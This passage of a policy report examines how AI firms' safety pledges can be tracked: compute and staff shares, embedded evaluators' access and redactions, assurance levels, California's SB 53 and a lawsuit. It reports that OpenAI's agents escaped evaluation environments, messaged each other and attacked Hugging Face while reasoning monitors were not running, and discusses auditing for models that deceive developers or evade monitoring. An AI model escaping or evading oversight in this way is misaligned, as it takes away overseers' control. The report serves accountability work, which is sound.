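| July 2027 | 8,100 | 0.2% | 0.06% |

The New Yorker's figure is ambiguous in the same way. OpenAI closed the team about ten months after announcing it, when the total would have been roughly 250 units (100 × 3^(10/12)). If the team had 2 per cent of that total, it had 5 units, which is what a pledge of 5 per cent a year would require, and if it had 1 per cent, it had half that. But if the sources meant 1 to 2 per cent of the July 2023 total, the team had only one or two units, which would fit the pledge only if OpenAI planned to provide most of the compute in the final year.

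The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could in principle still keep its promise as literally worded. But it is hard to believe that OpenAI planned to provide most of the compute later. If it had, it would have had no obvious reason to tell the team's leader that the commitment was unrealistic, if Murati did say that, or to disband the team three years early.

The speed of the chips matters too. Suppose a company has 100 chips, 20 of them old and 80 three times as fast. If it gives the old ones to safety researchers, they have 20 per cent of the chips but only 20 ÷ (20 + 240), or 7.7 per cent, of the computing power. Both percentages are correct, so a company that wanted to look generous would publish the share of chips rather than the share of computing power.

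Read literally, Altman's 2024 version is far more demanding than the original. In the example, a fifth of the July 2025 total is 180 units, nine times the 20 units first promised. But the new version also lets OpenAI count far more work, such as testing current models and blocking misuse. OpenAI could even count monitoring its own AI agents, which may be very useful but is not research into aligning superintelligence. Whether the new version is stronger or weaker depends on how much of this work OpenAI was already doing, which it didn't disclose in its 2025 progress update.

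A company's spending on computing could plausibly triple in a year. Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion, 3.8 times as much, in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If Anthropic had promised a fifth of the 2025 amount to safety and spent the same sum on it a year later, safety's share would have fallen from 20 to 5.2 per cent.

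Under the status scale proposed earlier, OpenAI's entry would read: "This commitment changed in 2024. OpenAI originally promised 20 per cent of its July 2023 compute for superintelligence alignment by July 2027. It now promises at least 20 per cent for safety across the company. The amount used cannot be publicly verified, but people who worked with the original team say it was far less."

### Who counts as safety staff

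Headcounts have much the same problem. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, said that about 30 of the company's staff had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that only about 16 were left. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) names eight people who had left, in addition to Sutskever and Leike.

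The names are the strongest part of this evidence, because anyone can check whether those people still work at OpenAI. The figure of 16 is weaker, because Kokotajlo had resigned in April and probably relied on what friends inside the company told him. He was also following one group of people, so his count would miss anyone hired to replace them. OpenAI's spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record, but didn't offer a different number.

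Definitions can change the picture even when nobody disputes the count. In this invented example, a company doubles its workforce from 1,000 to 2,000 in a year:

| Who counts as safety staff | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on control of future systems | 30 (3%) | 16 (0.8%) |
| Those researchers, plus people who test and filter current models | 100 (10%) | 166 (8.3%) |
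| Both groups, plus information security staff | 200 (20%) | 400 (20%) |

A critic could truthfully say that the company had lost nearly half its safety researchers, while its chief executive could claim, just as truthfully, that it had doubled its safety staff. An observer should take the definition of safety staff from the commitment and use the same one every year. For example, security staff count if the company promised to protect its model weights, but not if it promised research on superintelligence.

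A new team can also consist mostly of existing staff. Leike said in 2023 that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined Superalignment, according to AIwire. OpenAI was also advertising research and engineering jobs on the team, which is evidence that it intended to hire. An advertisement that stays up for months is harder to interpret, since the company may be expanding or may have failed to fill the post. Observers could have learned something about the team's plans from these advertisements, but nothing about its shortage of compute.

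Work can continue after a company closes the team doing it. OpenAI told the roughly 25 people left on Superalignment that it was reassigning them, and Kokotajlo said some of the remaining researchers had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. But a closed team no longer has a budget or a leader to argue for it. Kahn's sources said Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to win compute for the group. His departure may therefore have mattered more than the loss of one researcher in 25 would suggest.

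According to the New Yorker material that Mowshowitz discusses, OpenAI also dissolved its AGI-readiness team and no longer lists safety among its most significant activities on a US tax form. The form is an official record of how OpenAI describes itself, but the omission doesn't show that its budget changed.

An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" and works on the alignment team disputed the impression that the company's alignment work had declined. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, roon called the team one of OpenAI's largest research programmes and among those with the most compute, and said that when teams dissolve, the reason usually has more to do with the people involved than with the team's function. Roon is in a good position to know this, although the post contains no figures. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI does useful alignment work but thinks that most of it improves present and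 near-future systems, so in his view even a large budget for that work would not fulfil a promise about superintelligence.

### Newer promises and financial filings

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would work inside Anthropic to evaluate its models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each "expect to invest at least $1 billion" over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation* describes them as "committing" the money, but a company that spends less than it expected hasn't broken a promise. The money is for evaluation, which is only one part of AI safety.

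If Anthropic spends the $1 billion evenly, it will spend $200 million a year. That is about 1.1 per cent of its computing and infrastructure costs, if those continue at the rate of early 2026 ($17.9 billion a year). But evaluators need money for salaries more than for chips, and at an assumed cost of $500,000 a year each, $200 million would pay for 400 of them, which could transform outside evaluation.

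The $2 billion total may count some money twice. Anthropic currently pays for Accenture's work directly, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. If Accenture uses those fees to hire evaluators and both companies count the money as investment, the real total is smaller. Anthropic also hopes that governments or a pooled fund will eventually pay for embedded evaluation. If that happens soon, Anthropic could spend less than $1 billion even though the project is going well. To track this promise, outsiders would need to know how much each company paid each year, to whom and for what.

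Staff transfers need a similar breakdown. In November, Anthropic announced that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. The amount of labour this added depended heavily on how long they would stay. A hundred people provide about 12 person-years of labour if they work for six weeks, and 200 if they work for two years.

Companies have to be more careful in securities filings than in announcements, because outside auditors check the annual accounts and US law penalises materially false statements to investors. Filings are therefore good evidence of total costs. But US accounting rules have no category for AI safety, and a total for computing doesn't show how much went to safety research.

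*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, lists ten main takeaways, including $131 billion in hand and roughly $800 billion in compute commitments, but no figure for safety spending. Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety to sound like a normal company. If he is right, the bias in company statements depends on the audience, since a company may want its safety spending to look large to the public and modest to investors.

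A regular figure wouldn't be hard to design. Each year, a company could report how many hours of chip time it used for each broad purpose, on which type of chip, and how many full-time staff did that work. If the totals were commercially sensitive, it could publish percentages, and an auditor could check them against internal records. Companies would be tempted to relabel ordinary work as safety work, so the auditor would have to check the definitions as well as the arithmetic.

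### Why money doesn't prove that a practice works

Low spending can be strong evidence of failure when a promise clearly needs resources. If a company has promised to test every release and nobody has time to run the tests, it can't be keeping that promise. High spending is much weaker evidence of success. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it was "not guaranteed to succeed" at superintelligence alignment, even with the compute it was promising. The team also produced some research despite the shortage, including experiments published in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute hurt the team's more ambitious ideas, but nobody can know whether those ideas would have worked.

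Higher spending doesn't always mean better safety. If OpenAI's engineers found a way to monitor agents just as well with 5 per cent extra compute, instead of the roughly 20 per cent the company now estimates, a tracker that scored companies on spending would record a steep cut even though safety was no worse. Spending figures also don't show whether a company is properly using what it has paid for. For example, no budget would have shown that the filters Anthropic had built against bioweapons were off on its contractor platforms.

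## Inspection from inside the companies

Anyone with access to Anthropic's contractor platforms could have checked whether the filters were on. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders work inside their companies with roughly an employee's access. These embedded evaluators, called "embedded assessors" at OpenAI, could see test logs, internal models and decisions that no public scorecard covers. By mid-November both companies had chosen evaluators, but OpenAI had agreed to much less access than its chief executive had promised.

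### The pledges

Dario Amodei made Anthropic's pledge on 12 September, in an essay that urged AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do the same. He promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR carried by Boise State Public Radio.

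Outsiders had tested the companies' models for years, but mostly just before release and under strict contracts. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from some of these contracts. Assessors signed non-disclosure agreements, had to keep the terms of the agreement confidential, and needed OpenAI's written approval before they published anything. OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors, though some declined, and said payment never depended on the results.

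Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argued in late September that such testing comes too late. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose well before the models were finished, so tests of a final version could not have caught it. It concluded that evaluators needed "employee-equivalent access".

On 18 September, Anthropic said such access would let evaluators watch models develop during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. It said evaluators could also report incidents, look for blind spots and verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments. An evaluator checking those commitments could find out whether a company with no points for security on a public scorecard lacks an insider-threat programme or has one but hasn't disclosed it.

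### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. It will red-team models, test their safeguards, and assess their alignment. Accenture may do the same for other developers. Anthropic expected to name more evaluators "in the coming weeks", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

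Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture even though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic said it was paying directly because the work was important and urgent.

More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, set out minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence in a public letter on the day of the announcement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists three: AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them, and no payment should depend on its findings.

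Accenture has trouble meeting the second condition. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. This joint business is a more serious problem than Anthropic's payments to Accenture, since company auditors also take fees from the firms they audit. Accenture earns money by helping other firms use AI, so it could lose customers as well as its evaluation contract if it wrote a damaging report on Anthropic's models.

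Anthropic has also discussed embedded work with METR, which would fund the work itself. METR accepts no payment for evaluations, although *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access and tokens, which it also uses for research. In August, METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, so it can afford to turn down fees. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still questions METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Even an evaluator with no financial ties needs the company to invite it back, so it has some reason to avoid offending the company.

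In September, Anthropic's pledge had funding and a named firm to lead the work. Anthropic said many details of how embedded evaluation would operate were "still being worked out", so the practice was not yet operational. Separately, Anthropic aims to produce a policy proposal by 15 December on what governments should do about embedded evaluators.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for what it called a first phase. Each will get some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, depending on its task. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI lists source code, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with staff, and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training).

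Apollo's published terms, quoted by Mowshowitz, are the most detailed. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess.

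METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that this assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour that METR proposed. OpenAI and METR have only a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

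Transluce, a research lab that studies how AI systems behave, has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both organizations intend to add about eight weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results affect decisions to release models.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its researchers will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but people who want to know whether OpenAI keeps its promises will probably learn less from it than from the other three assessments.

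### Who can talk, and what assessors can publish

OpenAI must approve employees before Apollo can interview them. If anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be brought in before they have a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people. This arrangement is workable for technical questions, because an assessor usually knows which engineer to ask for. It is much worse for finding problems that nobody has thought to ask about, because an employee who knows of one has to go through the company before discussing it with the assessors.

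OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if that information supports Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to check them.

Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish what an employee says in conversation only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement that the fact is true. Suppose an employee mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. If Apollo can confirm this from the logs, it can publish it. If there are no logs, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions, but it can't report what the employee said.

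The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and an attestation is useful to readers because it commits the company to a specific claim. But employees are often most helpful where records are missing, and in those cases OpenAI can keep their evidence out of the report by refusing to attest to it. A tracker should treat a refusal as a finding and record the question that went unanswered.

### Measured against the pledge

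Altman had promised to match Anthropic, so Anthropic's description of embedded evaluation is a reasonable standard for OpenAI too. It is an imperfect standard because Anthropic published it six days after his pledge and he did not endorse each item.

| Item | Anthropic's description, September | OpenAI's terms, November |
|---|---|---|
| Internal systems | Access comparable to an employee's | Selected models, data and records for each task; no access to Slack, the internal messaging system |
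| Staff | Evaluators speak directly to employees | OpenAI chooses or approves interviewees; assessors can request others |
| Training | Evaluators watch models take shape | METR studies one large run; Goodfire helps to monitor runs |
| Decisions | Evaluators follow how the company builds and deploys models | Transluce may study how tests affect releases in 2027 |
| Safety commitments | Evaluators verify that the company keeps them | No assessor has this as its main task |
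| Duration | Investment planned over five years | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Publication | Evaluators inform the public; no reporting standard yet | Assessors publish after OpenAI's redactions |

None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI followed its own safety framework, and this is the gap that matters most for tracking commitments. Apollo's tests of OpenAI's claims about its models will be valuable, but an assessor could show that a model behaves well without learning whether managers skipped a required test before using it internally.

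OpenAI's pledge has moved from announcement to staffing, at least for a set of pilots. Apollo's team size and period of work are both stated, which is more specific than anything Anthropic announced in September. But a six-week engagement is not regular use, so the practice is not yet operational. The fairest label is "partially addressed". "Abandoned" would be wrong because OpenAI says it intends to go further, and "changed" would be premature because it has not withdrawn Altman's words.

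### OpenAI's case and the critics' case

OpenAI argues that embedded assessment has no settled standards and that someone has to start. It told NPR that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time" and to share what it learns. Its announcement linked the assessments to the September White House accord, in which the company agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the accord, but he objects that OpenAI cited it without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge.

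The claim about standards is only partly convincing. METR staff had already contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Apollo published principles for embedded evaluations in September 2026, and METR set out its own proposals in October. These are not an agreed set of rules, but Altman's phrase itself provided a standard, since OpenAI knows what access its employees have.

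Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She thinks these conversations matter because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate.

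Three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired were harsher. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that embedded auditing would work only with "employee-level access as opposed to being hired to do a specific job", and called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to quietly abandon. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. When he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise, nobody had a good answer.

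The published terms support the main complaint, although outsiders can't check Balesni's account of private conversations, and people who have just lost their jobs may judge their former employer severely. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI ostensibly dismissed the employees for inappropriately sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. He worries that the dismissals, justified or not, will make the remaining staff more cautious with assessors. In its reply to NPR, OpenAI discussed access and future plans but did not explain how approved interviewees and a ban on Slack amount to "employee-like access".

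The limits are easier to defend on security grounds. AI companies worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed that someone stole one of its keys to public models this year and that attackers later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. These are good reasons to make assessors work on company premises and devices, but weaker reasons to stop an assessor who is already there from reading messages about safety.

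### Working conditions in the summer reviews

OpenAI had tried closer inspection before the November agreements. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and the devices it lent them stayed in the building. They gave the company a 61-page report but published only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose those redactions.

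The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which METR and Redwood published in August, was more rushed. Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher initially had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered markedly less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

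Apollo's terms are better than either. Four months is long enough to follow up a surprising result, and readers will be able to learn where redactions weaken a conclusion. So OpenAI is right that access has deepened since the summer, but it is still well short of the pledge.

### METR's study of progress at Anthropic

The most informative result of deep access so far comes from a project outside both pledges. On 5 November METR published a study of how quickly Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the acceleration was due to AI. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the work began well before the embedded-evaluator commitment and is separate from it (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). A tracker should therefore credit Anthropic for the study but not count it as evidence that the September pledge is operational.

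Anthropic provided METR with internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys. METR also conducted about 15 interviews, which by agreement excluded some especially sensitive topics. Mowshowitz quotes METR as calling the access "unprecedented", although Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases. METR reached its conclusions independently but relied on Anthropic for much of its material, and two Anthropic researchers spent substantial time collecting data and commenting on the analysis.

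METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Considering the interviews and other evidence as well, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

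Access to unreleased models changed these numbers. An earlier estimate in one of Anthropic's system cards was about 1.7, and the newer internal models raised it to about 1.9. Outsiders who could see only public models could reasonably argue that, apart from one jump, progress had not sped up.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought AI assistance probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, with considerable uncertainty. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the measurement of speed. Staff said AI made them much more productive, but people are poor judges of such gains, and METR had itself criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a small staff survey with coarse questions. The benchmarks also cover "well-specified tasks", but research often involves deciding what the task should be.

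The study is directly relevant to the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's policy, which depends on whether the company can "observe or expect" a doubled pace of progress. The index estimate of 1.9 is just below two, but two is well inside the interval, so the benchmark data alone were not enough to determine whether Anthropic had observed a doubling. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra concluded from the report and the policy that the company had probably already crossed the threshold.

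The word "expect" makes a crossing easier to establish. METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would significantly hold back progress within 12 months, which suggests the pace could rise further. METR's study may have influenced Anthropic's declaration five days later, which relied on expectations for future models. But Anthropic was already preparing its own analysis when METR published, so it might have reached the same conclusion anyway.

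METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it warned that it might still be missing some. If it had stopped after six weeks, the length of Transluce's first engagement, it might have published different conclusions.

### What redactions cost the reader

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of particular bottlenecks. METR could say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement "more than we consider ideal".

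McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies speed up too, which would increase the danger METR was describing. This is a serious argument, because a detailed explanation of how to double the pace of AI research would be useful to every competitor.

Apollo Research makes the general case for this kind of arrangement, in which an outsider examines sensitive material and publishes only a conclusion, so the public learns whether a claim is true without seeing the secret behind it. The approach depends on readers trusting the evaluator. It works best for a narrow question, such as whether a company ran a required test, and less well for an estimate like METR's, where experts could reasonably get 1.5 or 2.5 from the same data.

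Usually nobody checks whether the company hid more than it needed to. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it identified the conclusions that rested on non-public evidence but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). A second evaluator could read the full version and report only on the redactions. This would make it harder for a company to hide embarrassing material among the sensitive passages, without revealing more secrets to the public.

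### Grades of assurance

When an evaluator is described as "embedded", readers learn where the evaluator works, but little about how much confidence to have in the result. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this explicit. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust from the company.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could certify | What could escape the auditor |
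|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; testing of one system, company documents, interviews with key staff | Standard tests found no sign of a particular dangerous ability | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; practice that differs from the documents |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; several systems, sample logs, decision records, past incidents, staff from several departments | The company's tests gave the reported results, and it followed its release procedure for this model | Problems in areas outside the sample; deliberate concealment |
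| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, all relevant staff and safety-related internal messages | The company has made no undeclared training runs above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, checks on the hardware | The company has obeyed a limit on compute, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion; compromised hardware suppliers |

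Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 would be very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They designed the top level for purposes such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would assume the other might cheat. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who know the work well but also stand to gain from more of it.

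For tracking commitments, the important step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2, the first level at which an auditor can confirm from direct evidence that a practice is operational. An AAL-1 auditor mostly reads the company's policy and tests a model. An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests and uses decision records and interviews to find out whether staff followed the policy.

The existing arrangements don't fit neatly into one level. Apollo's assessment has the length and some of the technical access of AAL-2, but OpenAI controls the interviews, and Apollo's four claims concern models rather than management decisions. METR's Anthropic study also involved access well beyond AAL-1, but covered only a single question. The six-day investigation at OpenAI included access to sensitive internal records but was shorter than a typical AAL-1 audit. Readers would learn much more from a label such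 as "AAL-2 for alignment testing, no assessment of release decisions" than from "embedded".

Critics of OpenAI's terms are asking for parts of AAL-3, which includes safety-related internal messages and interviews with all relevant staff. Altman may therefore have promised something that no AI company had yet worked out how to provide safely. That helps to explain the gap, but it doesn't excuse the lack of any check on OpenAI's own conduct, because AAL-2 already includes the decision records and wider interviews that such a check needs.

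Finding enough qualified auditors without business ties to the companies would probably be a bigger obstacle than money. Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. If Anthropic spread its planned investment evenly, it would spend $200 million a year, enough to pay for up to 200 audits at the lowest AAL-2 price.

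Even a good audit can soon become outdated, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each audit conclusion to state the conditions it depends on and to expire when those conditions no longer hold. The auditor's choice of what to examine matters just as much. An AAL-2 audit that left out Anthropic's contractor platforms would have missed the disabled bioweapon filters.

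## Legal duties and government follow-up

A government can demand information that a company would rather not give and can sue if a promise turns out to be false, whereas an embedded evaluator works on terms the company has agreed to and leaves when the contract ends. California now applies these government powers directly to AI safety commitments. Since January 2026, a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework also breaks state law, although the company still decides most of what the framework contains.

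### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), a law firm's note to clients. The text is available as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers "frontier developers", which have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. "Large frontier developers" are those that, together with their affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

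| Duty | Who | When | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and comply with it | Large developers | Review every year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | The framework, with redactions |
| Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments | By the day of release | The report, with redactions |
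| Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | Nothing |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Anonymised, combined information once a year, from 2027 |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements | All, about catastrophic risk; large ones, also about following their frameworks | Always | The statements, but often not the evidence |

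The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including danger thresholds, outside assessment, the security of model weights and risks from internal use. SB 53 doesn't set the thresholds or specify which tests a company should run. It does define a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

SB 53's deadline for model reports would settle disputes like the one over Google's "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the law, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available for others to use, whatever it calls the release, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. The law is less helpful with updates such as Deep Think, because each company's framework explains how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to need a report.

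The duty to report incidents mostly covers those that cause actual harm. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This deception must occur outside a test meant to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to the bill limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

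No injuries have been reported from the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, so it probably fits only the deception category, if any. OpenAI could argue that the agents exploited software flaws and did not deceive anyone. If the attack qualified, the company had to report it by 5 August, counting from its public disclosure on 21 July. However, Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's governance, notes that an OpenAI team saw agents from separate test environments messaging each other as early as May. One could therefore argue that the company discovered the problem much earlier. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts these reports from public records requests.

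A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which legislators reduced from $10 million. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Anthropic spent an average of about $2 million an hour on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so the maximum penalty for one violation equals about half an hour of that spending. For companies this size, bad publicity and the prospect of handing over internal records in court are probably much stronger deterrents than the fine.

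### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The duty to comply with a framework led to a public dispute within six weeks of taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. As a precaution, it treated the model as "high" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, a first for its launches. The Midas Project, the watchdog behind the Seoul Commitment Tracker, alleged that OpenAI had violated the framework and therefore SB 53. Not For Private Gain cites a Fortune article of 10 February that reported both sides.

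The Midas Project read the framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment for any model with a high cybersecurity rating. Such safeguards protect against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages their work or hides what it can do. OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place before the release. The company replied that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the model's system card.

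The dispute is partly about what the model could do. OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. If those tests missed signs of long-range autonomy, the safeguards would have been necessary even on OpenAI's reading.

The other disagreement is about whether a company can clarify a framework in a different document on the day the clarification first applies. If the system card only explained what the framework already meant, OpenAI didn't need to amend the framework. If the card added a new condition, it arguably changed the framework, and SB 53 requires a company to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI's good faith might not excuse it, because the law's exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith applies to the ban on misleading statements, not to the duty to follow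 the framework.

No public ruling appears to have resolved any of this. In September, Not For Private Gain still wrote only that "some have claimed" the release broke the law. The fairest tracker entry would be "disputed", listed with the clause and both readings. OpenAI could have avoided the argument by clarifying the clause before it had a model to release, when nobody would have suspected it of choosing the meaning that suited it.

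### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older and much broader laws and does not mention SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other allows public officials to act against a public nuisance, which is something that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

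The Unfair Competition Law lets the state rely on statements made outside a safety framework. Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly, tested them in secure environments and kept the tests under strict control and constant oversight. He says these assurances were misleading because OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". To win on this point, he doesn't need to show that OpenAI called these assurances commitments.

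OpenAI has acknowledged, as Not For Private Gain recounts, that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched the server and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. These facts are hard to reconcile with a promise of constant oversight, but less so with a vaguer statement that monitoring is important, so much depends on exactly what OpenAI had said and when.

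The nuisance claim is about danger more than honesty. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state argues that unsafe testing could do more harm to companies, public bodies and people online than good to society. If a court agreed, a company could lose such a case without ever having promised anything. This would partly answer the objection that companies can protect themselves by promising less.

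OpenAI told CBS News that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the company also cites the technical and independent reports it has published, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. It says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

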